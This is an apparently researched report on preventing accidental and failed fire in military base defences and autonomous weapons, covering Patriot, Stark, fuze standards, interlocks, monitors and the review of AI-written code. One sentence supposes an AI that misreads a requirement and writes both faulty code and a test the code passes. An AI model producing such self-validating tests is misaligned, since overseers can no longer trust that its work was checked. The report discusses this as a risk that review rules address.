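When Patriot's radar first picked up an object that looked like a Scud, the software predicted where the object would be next. It then processed only the radar echoes from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the software confirmed it as a Scud. If the prediction was wrong, the missile's echo fell outside the gate and the software discarded it.

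The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second. The software converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one third does in decimal. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, stored numbers in 24 bits, so it cut the digits off after 23 binary places and used a number slightly smaller than 0.1.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
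| Number stored in place of 0.1 | 0.0999999046 |
| Error for each tenth of a second | 0.0000000954 seconds |
| Tenths of a second in 100 hours | 3,600,000 |
| Total error after 100 hours | 0.343 seconds |

GAO calculated that this error shifted the gate by 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. GAO's own figure for a Scud's speed is 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which gives a shift of about 575 metres. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion because, according to GAO, a battery would lose track of Scuds after running for about 20 hours, and this one had been running for more than 100.

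The slow clock should have been harmless. Skeel points out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If both pulse times are wrong by the same one part in a million, a one-second gap between them is wrong by about a millionth of a second, during which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

The error became serious because programmers had only partly corrected it. When they adapted the software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted the clock time more accurately. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not add it to all of them. The computer could then subtract a time converted the old way from one converted the new way, which left the full error of a third of a second in the result.

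The Army had two weeks' warning of the fault. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Patriot would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, so officials could have worked out that this would happen after 20 hours, but they did not. They assumed that other crews ran the system for shorter periods, because its designers had expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours in each place. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews about "very long run times", without saying how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

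The crew could have reset the clock by rebooting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. But a Scud might arrive at any moment, so they had good reason to leave the computer running, and nobody had told them how dangerous it was to do so. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data revealed the problem.

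Even with a correct clock, the battery might not have stopped the missile. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

### The drone taken for a friend at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American troops and wounded dozens at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two unnamed American officials, who said that the drone flew in low while an American drone was returning to the base. The defenders may have confused the two, and they did not try to shoot down the attacker.

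The officials spoke a day after the attack and based this on preliminary accounts, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. Early explanations can change, as the one for the F-15Es lost over Kuwait in 2026 did. It is also unclear from the officials' account whether the defenders' screens showed one drone or two. If there were two tracks, the defenders needed a way to tell which drone was theirs, such as an IFF reply. If there was only one, they may have matched it to the drone they were expecting, not realising there was another.

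If the officials were right, this was the opposite of the mistake that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003. A safe corridor for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board recommended for Patriot, is one way to avoid shooting them down. But if an automatic gun treats every drone in the corridor as friendly, an attacker who has watched the base for a few days can send a drone along the same route.

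### The gun in standby on USS Stark

At about 21:09 on 17 May 1987, two Exocet anti-ship missiles hit the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. An Iraqi fighter had fired them during Iraq's war with Iran. The Stark had anti-aircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun, decoy launchers and a Phalanx, but its crew used none of them.

The Navy completed its inquiry that June and later released a redacted copy (Department of the Navy, 2018). Investigators found that the Phalanx had been in standby throughout the attack, powered on but unable to engage anything. Nobody had switched it to automatic mode or to manual mode, in which it tracks a target but a person has to fire. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officer in charge. At 21:04 a colleague sent someone to find him.

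The crew had been following the fighter on radar, but the officers on watch assumed it would fly past. At 21:03 a sailor asked permission to send it a warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. The fighter turned towards the ship at about 21:05, but nobody noticed the turn until 21:07, around the time the pilot fired the first missile. The crew then had about two minutes to get people to the empty consoles, decide what to do and fire.

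The rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend the ship. They made the captain responsible for protecting it and specified that the force did not intend to absorb a first attack. But the captain believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his watch officers did.

The Phalanx also had a badly connected wire, which made it fail one of its tests intermittently, but an officer had told the captain that it would still work in a special combat setting. The crew had not fired it since 22 March. They wrongly believed that they could practice firing it only in approved gunnery areas.

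The captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. His concern was reasonable in a busy gulf, but it explains only why the gun did not fire by itself. An operator at the console could still have fired it in manual mode.

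Automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, while the Phalanx stood near the stern, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire. However, the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the combat system as a whole could have defended the ship "if properly employed". U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives a slightly different sequence, in which the crew put the Phalanx into standby at about 21:08, but in both accounts it was in standby when the missiles arrived.

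Less than 14 months later, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the same region. They mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

An air base with a Phalanx would face the Stark crew's choice between automatic mode and standby every day, because a gun in automatic mode could endanger aircraft using the runway. If the crew put it in standby for each landing, they would have to remember to switch it back. Physical safeguards, such as Denmark's disconnected missile cables, can also leave a weapon unable to fire in a surprise attack.

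### Conditions missing from the data

Software that learns to recognise targets from examples may fail when it encounters something that was not in those examples. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* covers a report on this problem by Arthur Holland Michel of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. He argues that battlefields vary more than any data developers can use to build and test a weapon. For example, a camera trained in bright desert light might misread the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning.

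In a 2020 video demonstration, an executive of a military sensor company showed software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. A crew tired of false alarms might set such software to ignore trees, which could make it miss people too.

An attacker can also deliberately make a weapon's software misidentify a target. Researchers stuck a paper label on an apple and got an image-recognition program to identify it as an iPod. An attacker might be able to shape or paint a drone so that the software behind a base's cameras identifies it as a bird. The crew can watch for this weakness if testers have found it, but otherwise has no reason to doubt the software until the drone hits.

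These examples come from demonstrations and experiments, so they show that such errors are possible but not how often they would let a real attacker through. In a related combat case at Dhahran, Patriot used rules that programmers had written by hand, but they had designed the system for slower targets and much shorter running times. The drone at Port Shuaiba was also of a type that American forces rarely met, but the sensors apparently did not detect it, so recognition software would have had nothing to classify.

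Designers could program a weapon to hold fire on anything that looks unlike its training data. That would protect an unusual friendly aircraft, such as a new type of drone arriving at the base for tests. It would also let every new type of enemy drone through until someone updated the software.

### A lost link

Many weapons need a radio or cable link to an operator or a distant radar. Designers have to decide whether the weapon will hold fire, return to base or continue with its last orders if the link fails. The first version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, did not allow semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to select new targets after losing contact.

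This rule keeps a drone that has lost contact with its operator from targeting a friendly truck. A similar default on a base's defences would let an enemy disable them without destroying anything. Suppose a gun at an airfield receives its tracks from a radar on the far side of the runway, and a person approves each shot over the same network. If an attacker jams the network, or a digger cuts the cable, the gun will not fire, even though it is loaded and powered. The crew could give the gun its own radar and permission to fire without approval, but it would then be as isolated as the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado.

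A lost link can also make friendly fire more likely, as it did on the USS Gettysburg, whose crew had to treat unidentified aircraft as hostile. If the crew had been ordered to fire only at targets they had identified as hostile, the same fault might have led them not to fire at a real missile.

### The price of caution

Classification software often gives each track a score for how closely it resembles an attack. If the score is above a set threshold, the software flags the track as hostile. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more friendly aircraft.

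In this invented example, a base tracks 1,000 objects, 10 hostile and 990 friendly. The software has a loose and a strict setting.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hostile tracks flagged | 95% | 80% |
| Share of friendly tracks flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hostile tracks flagged | 9.5 | 8 |
| Hostile tracks missed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Friendly tracks flagged | 9.9 | 1 |

The loose setting classifies 99 per cent of friendly tracks correctly, but about half of the tracks it flags are friendly because friendly tracks far outnumber hostile ones. If a gun fired at every track flagged on the loose setting, it would shoot at about ten friendly aircraft. On the strict setting it would shoot at only one, but it would miss two attackers on average instead of 0.5.

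Which setting is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. The strict setting shoots at about 8.9 fewer friendly aircraft than the loose one but lets through 1.5 more attackers. The loose setting is better only if a missed attacker does more than about six times as much harm as a shot at a friendly aircraft. That might be true if the attackers are missiles aimed at a barracks and the friendly aircraft are cheap drones, but it is less likely if the friendly aircraft have crews.

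The answer also depends on how many attackers there are. In a raid where 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the strict setting would miss 20 attackers and the loose setting would miss five. The loose setting would then be better if a missed attacker did more than about half as much harm as a shot at a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were 4,000 friendly objects for each hostile one in Iraq in 2003. At that ratio, the loose setting would be better only if a missed attacker did more than about 240 times as much harm as a shot at a friendly aircraft.

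A commander should therefore be willing to change the threshold as the danger changes, though this is difficult at the moment of change. The Stark's watch was set up for a quiet evening when the missiles came. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trained for a heavy missile attack but mostly saw friendly aircraft.

### "Always" and "never"

People who design and control nuclear weapons have faced a similar conflict since the Cold War. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and it must never work otherwise. Neither requirement can be met perfectly, and measures that help meet one often make the other harder to meet.

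At Goldsboro in 1961, a switch left on "safe" prevented an accidental nuclear explosion. In the 1960s, a safety device in the W47, an American warhead for submarine missiles, could have prevented an intended one. The device was a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, which a motor had to pull out before the warhead could work. The wire became brittle with age and could break or stick, so many of the warheads might have failed in a war.

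Adding locks to a weapon makes accidental release less likely, but it also makes the weapon more likely to fail when it should act. Suppose a weapon has five locks that work independently, and each opens 99 per cent of the time when it should. All five will then open about 95 per cent of the time. If an unwanted signal has a 1 in 100 chance of opening each lock, it will open all five once in ten billion times. A sixth lock would make that 100 times rarer and reduce reliability by only about one percentage point. But if a single fault could open several locks at once, the sixth lock would add much less protection and still reduce reliability.

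The software of an autonomous weapon near a base must distinguish a valid order from a fault or a forgery, and must also determine from sensor data whether an attack is under way. The locks on a nuclear weapon need only check the order, because people decide whether to use the weapon.

Failing to fire and firing by mistake are also closer in harm at a base than they are with nuclear weapons. In peacetime, nuclear planners can accept many delays and locks because one accident could kill a city's population. At a base, missing a hostile drone and shooting at a friendly helicopter might each kill a handful of people, so it isn't clear which mistake is more important to prevent. A gun beside a runway may also have to be ready within seconds and safe again a minute later, while a nuclear bomb can stay locked in storage for years.

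### When better sensors help

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while better information can reduce both. Suppose the base in the invented example adds a camera as accurate as the radar software on its loose setting, and the gun fires only if both flag a track as hostile. If their errors are independent, the gun will engage about nine of the ten attackers and shoot at a friendly aircraft only once in about 10,000 friendly tracks. It would engage more attackers and shoot at fewer friendly aircraft than it would with radar alone on the strict setting.

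A second check helps much less if its errors are related to those of the first. A camera adds little in fog, and small, distant drones may be hard for both radar and cameras to classify. In the Tornado shooting, for example, the software and the operators both relied on the same failed transponder.

More sensors cannot fix every failure to act. They might have helped at Port Shuaiba, especially if they had covered the sky overhead. At Tower 22, if the early account is right, a coded reply from the returning drone could have shown which drone was friendly. At Dhahran, the radar was good enough, but the battery needed a restart or the corrected software. The Stark's crew had already detected the fighter and needed someone at the gun.

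Sometimes no sensor can tell friendly drones from hostile ones in time, as in Ukraine, where both armies fly identical quadcopters. Tracking a drone for another few seconds might reveal where it is heading, but it also lets the drone get closer. The Pentagon's memorandum of September 2026 instructs commanders to weigh that delay as a risk in itself.

Someone then has to decide how many friendly aircraft to put at risk to stop one attacker. Commanders can decide part of this in advance, for example by using a strict setting while their own drones are returning and a looser one during a raid. That will not help if the attacker arrives with the returning drones, as may have happened at Tower 22.

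## Which engineering safeguards prevent accidental release?

Some of the strictest safety rules for munitions apply to the parts closest to the explosive. The safe-and-arm device in a munition's fuze works the same way whether a pilot, a short circuit or software started the launch, so it is as useful in an autonomous weapon as in any other. Safeguards further out control the motor, gun or bomb rack, and the outermost are in the software that determines when to fire.

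### Inside the fuze

A warhead's main charge is hard to set off. It needs a shock from a booster charge, which needs one from a small, sensitive detonator. In an artillery shell, a rotor typically holds the detonator out of line with the booster. If the detonator goes off in storage, it may wreck the fuze, but the explosion should not reach the booster.

Two locks hold the rotor in place. When the gun fires, the acceleration pushes a small weight back against a spring, which opens one lock. Grooves in the barrel spin the shell, and the spin opens the other. Gears then make the rotor turn slowly, so the shell travels a safe distance before the detonator lines up with the booster. Once they line up, the fuze is armed, and an impact or a proximity sensor can set off the warhead.

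Most fuzes of the First World War had a single safety mechanism. In the U.S. Army briefing *Proving Fuze Safety*, Redington (2024) traces the requirement for two independent launch conditions to the Second World War. The requirement is now part of MIL-STD-1316, the American standard for fuze safety. The latest revision, F, dates from 2017, and SAI Global's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) lists it as current.

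The previous revision, E, which Integrated Publishing has posted online, explains the rule in detail. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming by itself, and the features must respond to different physical conditions. At least one has to sense something that happens after the munition starts to move. Designers should avoid relying on conditions that the fuze might meet before launch, such as the jolts of a truck journey. Nobody should be able to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

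A fuze-safety briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, adds that velocity and acceleration do not count as different conditions. A munition that falls off a forklift has both, so the fall could open two locks even if one relied on velocity and the other on acceleration.

The rule is harder to apply to drones. A quadcopter lifts off gently, and even a catapult launch is mild compared with a gun's. The designer might use airspeed and distance flown instead, but a strong wind can produce an airspeed reading on a parked drone, and a faulty satellite receiver can show movement when there was none. Revision E accepts a launch command as one of the conditions only if the command irreversibly commits the munition to launch, and a drone that can land and take off again has no obvious point at which launch becomes irreversible.

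Many modern fuzes have no rotor, and their detonator is always in line with the booster. The detonator contains an explosive so insensitive that only a sharp, high-voltage pulse will set it off, and electronic switches prevent that pulse. Janow (2012), in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*, described the plan for revision F, which would require such a fuze to have at least three switches and two separate logic devices to control them. At least one switch would have to be dynamic, which means it passes energy only while it keeps turning on and off, so a short circuit that holds it closed does not arm the fuze.

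Janow also described a rule that designers should isolate the fuze's safety features from the munition's other processes. If they cannot, any shared parts that enable those features, including software, count as part of the fuze and must meet the fuze standard. A drone maker who lets the targeting computer unlock the warhead would therefore have to prove that the targeting software meets that standard. Most makers would probably find it easier to keep the targeting computer separate from the fuze's safety features.

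After a normal launch, a fuze will arm whether the weapon is heading for a friendly jet or an enemy missile, because the fuze cannot distinguish between them.

### How rarely a fuze may fail

The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* limits how often the safety system may fail in each phase, and Redington's briefing gives the same figures. "Functioning" means the fuze sets off its explosive train.

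| Phase | Limit for unwanted arming | Limit for unwanted functioning |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before a tube-launched munition leaves its tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| From then until safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limit on arming is looser during launch because the locks are designed to open then, leaving fewer to prevent early arming. If a base stores 10,000 munitions that only just meet the standard, there is about a 1 per cent chance that one will arm or explode before a launch begins. If the force launches all 10,000, about ten may arm too close to the launcher. An armed fuze will not necessarily explode, but fewer barriers remain to prevent it. These figures do not establish whether a manufacturer can prove such low rates.

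Safe separation is the distance beyond which an explosion poses an acceptable hazard to the launcher and its crew. On a large base, a missile could pass that point and still be above a friendly barracks. Revision E allows for this by extending the calculation, where necessary, to the point where friendly forces no longer need protection. Designers could meet that requirement with a longer arming delay, but then the missile could not destroy a drone already close to the launcher.

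### Strong links and weak links

An accident can burn, crush or electrify a weapon in ways that resemble parts of a real launch. The breakup of the bomber over Goldsboro, for example, produced most of the signs of a deliberate drop. Since the late 1970s, American nuclear designers have dealt with this by placing the parts that detonate the warhead behind a barrier that blocks electrical energy. Only switches called strong links can let energy through.

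A strong link is a switch built to stay open in a crash or fire up to a specified severity. One strong link typically closes only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses that represents a human decision to use the weapon. If the pattern has 24 pulses of two kinds, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns, so electrical noise is very unlikely to produce the right one. Another strong link closes in response to the weapon's motion in flight.

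No switch survives every fire, so designers add weak links. A weak link is a part, such as a capacitor, that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong link. Designers put the two close together so that they heat up at about the same rate, and the weak link should therefore fail before the fire destroys the strong link.

The Pentagon set its numerical targets for nuclear weapons in 1968. In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash, it must be below one in a million. The pre-launch limit for conventional fuzes is also one in a million, but it applies to ordinary storage and handling, where the nuclear target is 1,000 times stricter.

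A strong link responds to the correct pattern whether or not the person who sent it had good reason to. A weak link helps only if it fails first, which may not happen if a fire heats the weapon unevenly.

Designers of autonomous weapons could adapt the pulse pattern. A gun might enter live mode only after a crew member plugs in a key that holds a long code stored nowhere in the gun's own software, so a bad update alone could not put the gun into live mode. But a gun that has to react to mortar shells within seconds would have the key in place all day, so the code would protect it only during storage and repair.

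### Switches, pins and stray current

The rocket motor needs its own safeguards because the warhead's fuze does not control it. American ignition systems have the same limit as fuzes, one failure in a million before intentional arming. Guns and bomb racks also have switches and pins between the firing command and the release.

| Safeguard | How it works | Cause of accident it blocks | How it can fail |
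|---|---|---|---|
| Arming switch | It keeps the firing circuit open until someone sets it to "arm" | A practice launch or a false software command | A crew with unclear orders sets it |
| Removable pin | It blocks the firing current or the moving part of a rack | A power surge or a clumsy hand | A hurried crew pulls it early |
| Key or firing plug | The circuit is incomplete without it, and the technician keeps it | A colleague at the console launches a live weapon in a test | Someone leaves it in or uses a spare |
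| Weight-on-wheels switch | It blocks release while the landing gear carries the aircraft's weight | A release signal to a parked aircraft | Mechanics raise the aircraft on jacks |
| Shielding and filters | They keep radio energy out of the firing circuit | Current from a nearby radar or jammer | A cover is open or a cable is damaged |

The key is especially useful in a workshop because the person most at risk controls it. If the petty officer on the Taiwanese corvette had needed a supervisor's key to connect a live missile, he could not have practised alone on one.

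A weight-on-wheels switch suits an uncrewed jet but not a quadcopter or a gun on a truck. When the jet is on jacks, its wheels carry no weight, so the switch gives the same reading as in flight. Mechanics often jack up aircraft to test the landing gear, and a safe procedure would have them unload the weapons first.

Radio energy is a hazard because any wire can act as an antenna. In a strong radar beam, a cable may pick up enough current to heat the thin wire inside an electric igniter. Engineers therefore measure the igniter's no-fire threshold, which Janow defines as the level at which it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing, with 95 per cent confidence. They must then show that the strongest current interference could induce is below this threshold by a safety margin. The tests also cover static electricity, lightning and the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

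These tests apply to weapons in their normal condition. A technician who removes a cover or unplugs a connector may also remove some of the shielding against an air base's many radars and jammers. Engineers can reduce the danger by limiting what the weapon does during a check. According to the NDIA briefing, the U.S. Army's fuze safety board prefers built-in tests that check only whether circuits are continuous. It does not support tests that operate the safety features or power up more of the fuze than necessary. However, a continuity test cannot show whether the locks will open when they should.

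### Zones on a map

The safeguards described so far would work on a weapon with no software. An autonomous weapon also needs limits on where it may attack. Before each release, its software can check whether the weapon and the target are both inside the engagement zone, and whether any no-fire zone lies between them or behind the target. The last check matters for guns because shells that miss keep flying past the target.

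A Swedish drone test that journalists covered in September 2026 relied on a human-drawn map to limit the drone, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Scaleout Systems, a Swedish AI company, supplied the software for a cheap loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the best target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link. People had set its parameters, and a pilot stood by to take over.

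The public accounts do not explain whether the map only set the drone's search area or also prevented the software from releasing the explosive outside it. The difference matters when a target moves. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes another winter trial, at Karlskoga in Sweden, in which a drone that lost sight of its target flew to the target's last known position and resumed pursuit. The article mentions no boundary. Without one, a vehicle driving towards friendly troops could lead the drone to them.

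A zone works only if the weapon's position estimate is accurate. The Karlskoga drone calculated a target's position from its own position and its camera view. Scaleout reports that satellite drift and changes between video frames caused errors, but averaging many frames brought the estimate within 1 to 2 metres of the true position. Processing takes about 30 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 centimetres. Errors of this size would matter little if planners left a 100-metre margin around the zone.

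A false satellite signal could cause a much larger error. If the receiver puts the drone 2 km east of its true position, the software will place every target about 2 km too far east. The drone and its target could then both appear to be in the zone when they are actually over a friendly base. A correct position does not help if the map is out of date, for example because a friendly patrol has moved into the zone.

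A drone might also leave its zone because something breaks. Defence Online (2025) reported in July on a flight demonstration of a containment system called CURBER. Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF* describes CURBER as a system for keeping a drone inside a predefined area even after a technical malfunction. The developers had spent 18 months on it and flew it on two types of drone. Containment keeps the aircraft in the area, but a missile it launches can still cross the boundary.

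### An independent monitor

If the zone check is part of the main software, one fault can disable both the software and the check. Engineers can instead run the check on a small, separate computer with its own power supply and sensors. This computer needs only a few fixed rules, which engineers can verify thoroughly, whereas the main software may include an image-recognition model with millions of parameters, too complex to test in every possible case.

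To fire, the main software sends a request to the monitor, which checks that the weapon is in the zone, that the attack period is under way, and that no maintenance key is in place. If all three conditions hold, the monitor briefly closes its own switch in the firing circuit. Because this switch is in series with the main one, the monitor can prevent a shot but cannot start one.

The same idea works in crewed aircraft. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and briefly takes over the controls. The system needs data only on the aircraft's path and the height of the terrain, not on the pilot's plan.

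Such a monitor can check where and when a weapon fires more reliably than whom it fires at. It could stop a drone from firing in a hangar if its position reading was correct, but it would probably have let Patriot fire at the British Tornado, because the battery was allowed to fire into that airspace. If the monitor and the main software use the same satellite receiver, a wrong position reading will affect both. A broken monitor may also keep its switch open and prevent a working gun from firing during an attack.

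### Time limits and lost links

A time limit caps the harm a weapon can do if its other safeguards fail. The Swedish drone finished its mission in less than six minutes, so a ten-minute limit would not have interrupted it. A timer that starts at launch is safer than a calendar clock because a wrong date or time zone does not affect it. However, a gun that guards a base day and night cannot have such a short limit. Its crew could renew its permission to fire every few hours, but if they forgot, the gun would be as useless in an attack as the one on the Stark.

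The designer of a weapon with a radio link also has to decide when the link counts as lost. Radio links often drop out for a fraction of a second, so a drone that reacts after half a second may abandon missions because of brief interference. But if a drone flying at 20 metres a second waits ten seconds, it covers 200 metres while nobody can stop it.

The best response to a lost link depends on where the weapon is. A parked weapon should leave live mode, since it has nothing useful to attack. A drone in flight could return home, which saves the drone but may bring an armed munition back to a crowded base. It would be safer to disarm the drone and land it in an empty field chosen in advance. Over enemy territory, the commander might prefer the drone to finish its mission, but then nobody could call it off if friendly troops arrived.

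The simplest rule for a fixed gun that loses its link is to hold fire, but this may leave the base undefended if an attacker jams the link. Designers could let the gun keep tracking and fire only at objects that don't resemble any friendly aircraft, such as small shells falling steeply at high speed. The gun would still stop mortar fire, but slow drones would get through.

Scaleout tested the loss of a link in another demonstration, this time with the Swedish Air Force. According to Tom's Hardware, the testers weakened and then cut the connection to one of two ground computers. The isolated computer kept analysing its sensor data and stored the results. After the link returned, it sent critical alerts ahead of routine data. The test covered only detection, but if a supervised weapon kept firing while cut off, its supervisor would learn about a mistake only afterwards.

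### Making a weapon safe again

Some munitions fail to explode, and some drones return unused. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* requires an electrically fired fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes after its armed life ends or a fault occurs. Janow reported that revision F would replace the fixed period with the shortest practical time and require that no single fault could prevent the energy from draining. Designers must also include features that help disposal teams make a fuze safe.

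A drone still carries its explosive after its capacitor is drained. A handler standing beside it cannot see whether the capacitor is empty, and an indicator light might be wrong. For weapons designed to return, the closest precedent in the fuze standard may be its treatment of mines. Janow's outline of revision F included additional rules for letting friendly forces pass a mine and for approaching, recovering and redeploying it. A loitering munition that lands without finding a target poses much the same problems for the people who recover it.

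Self-destruction ends the flight of a weapon that has gone astray. American test ranges use flight termination systems to do this, and their standard, TRMC's *FTS Commonality*, covers both commanded and automatic termination. The missile that a Taiwanese crew launched by accident in 2016 had no such device. A device that works only on command needs a radio link, while an automatic one might destroy a working weapon after a false alarm. Wreckage falling on a base can also start a fire, so designers may prefer to disable the warhead and let the drone land.

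### Grading software by what it controls

Software does not wear out like a spring or a switch, so its failure rate is hard to estimate. *MIL-STD-882E*, the U.S. Department of Defense's standard for system safety, therefore grades software by how much control it has over a hazard. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people who buy weapons, explains that the assessment must include hazards from AI and autonomous weapons.

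The standard has five control categories. It combines the category with the severity of the possible accident into a criticality index, and an index of 1 requires the most work. The examples below are invented, and the last column gives the index for an accident that could kill someone.

| Control category | Example at a base | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it acts, and nothing can intervene in time | A gun fires on mortar shells within a second | 1 |
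| 2. Semi-autonomous: it acts, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | A launcher counts down while a monitor can stop it | 1 |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: another control must complete its command, and there are independent backups | Software proposes a shot, and a person has to fire | 2 |
| 4. Influential: it provides safety information for decisions | A screen shows where friendly patrols were an hour ago | 3 |
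| 5. No safety impact | A program orders spare parts | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run detailed safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can skip the design analysis too. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes grading software by how much control it has as unique to MIL-STD-882E.

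MIL-STD-882E classes software as "autonomous" if nothing can stop it in time, whereas the American weapons directive defines the term by who selects the target. A supervised gun whose operator has half a second to react could therefore belong in category 1.

The grading can underestimate the influence of software that only informs people. The captain of the USS Gettysburg relied on the display when he ordered the shots, but its software might belong in category 3 or 4 because the display did not fire the missiles. A developer could also get a lower grade by adding a person who approves each shot. If that person has no other source of information and almost always agrees, the software has nearly as much control as before, but its code may get less scrutiny.

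Engineers who build fault trees often use a harsher rule. They assume that the software will fail, then ask whether the hardware can still prevent an accident. Smith, in a briefing on software in fault trees, quotes guidance that a software failure must be given a probability of 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. Redington describes the same practice for fuzes. If software controls the trigger but a mechanical device blocks an explosion in all but one case in a million, the combined risk is 1 × 1/1,000,000, which meets the limit even if the software always fails.

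This rule greatly raises the estimated risk in the earlier invented example of a gun on a base. With unloading as an added precaution, the estimate was about one accident in a billion start-ups. But mode selection, target recognition and the zone interlock could all depend on software. If each is given a failure probability of 1, the only barrier left is the crew's habit of unloading the gun, which they forget once in 1,000 times. The risk is then one in 1,000 start-ups, or about one accident a day for a force that starts 1,000 guns daily. Nobody would expect that many accidents, but the calculation shows how much the lower estimate depends on trusting the software. To reach one in a million without relying on the software, the designers would need another physical barrier that fails no more than once in 1,000 times and does not depend on the crew's memory.

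### Who checks code written by AI

Developers now use AI to write some of the software that these safeguards depend on. A Pentagon instruction titled "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Under the instruction, AI-written code counts as "unverified input" and developers are fully accountable for it. The instruction encourages the use of AI in general because officials expect faster and better software.

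AI-written code has to go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code written by people. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, this includes scripts and automated tests as well as the program itself. This is sensible because an AI that misunderstands a requirement could write both faulty code and a test that the code passes. Development teams also have to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. After an accident, investigators could use those records to find other weapons with code from the same source.

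The rule guarantees that a person looks at a change, but that person may not notice what is wrong with it. For example, a changed restart setting might look harmless to a reviewer who has never seen the weapon in a workshop. A fault can also be in code that nobody changed. Before the attack on Dhahran, human programmers improved Patriot's time conversion in some places and missed others, so a reviewer who read only the new lines might have found nothing wrong. If AI lets developers produce changes faster, reviewers will have less time for each one unless the force hires more reviewers.

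Reading code reveals little about how well an autonomous weapon recognises targets. The trained model that recognises them consists mostly of numbers, and a reviewer cannot tell from these whether it will mistake a friendly fuel truck for a missile launcher, so developers have to test it on examples. The Pentagon's instruction partly addresses this by requiring performance checks before an AI-enabled capability goes into use and continuous monitoring afterwards.

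Frequent retraining makes it harder to keep those checks up to date. Hall says an American weapon's initial safety assurance should be complete before full engineering development begins, but a model can change many times after that. Scaleout's platform can combine what separate units have learned and send an updated model to a whole swarm "without manual intervention". A swarm could learn to recognise a new type of camouflage within days. But if the update also made the model worse at recognising friendly trucks, every drone would have the same fault, and no one would have reviewed the update unless the force had added that step.

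## Which command safeguards limit the risk?

A weapon cannot be used until every lock on it is open, so armed forces have rules about who may open each lock and when. The rules are especially detailed for armed aircraft, which go from storage to live fire and back repeatedly.

### One armed drone, from the store to the runway and back

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is due to fly with two air-to-ground missiles. Procedures differ between air forces, and this sortie is a simplified composite, but the order of events is typical.

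| Stage | Who approves it | What that person checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The officer in charge of the munitions store | The order matches the day's flying programme |
| Loading | The chief of the loading crew | The weapon circuits have no power and the safety pins are in |
| Arming | The supervisor of the arming area | The aircraft faces a safe direction and its switches are on "safe" |
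| Departure | The control tower | The air defenders have the aircraft's route, times and IFF code |
| Engagement | A commander with authority to use force | The target is lawful and no friendly forces are in the way |
| Return | The supervisor of the arming area | The pins are back in before the aircraft goes near others |

The missiles start in a separate store, far enough from the flight line that an explosion at one should not cause one at the other. If the drone goes live during a check in its hangar, it has no missiles to fire. Loitering munitions are harder to separate from their warheads, which are often built into the aircraft, but a base can store the munitions away from their batteries or launchers.

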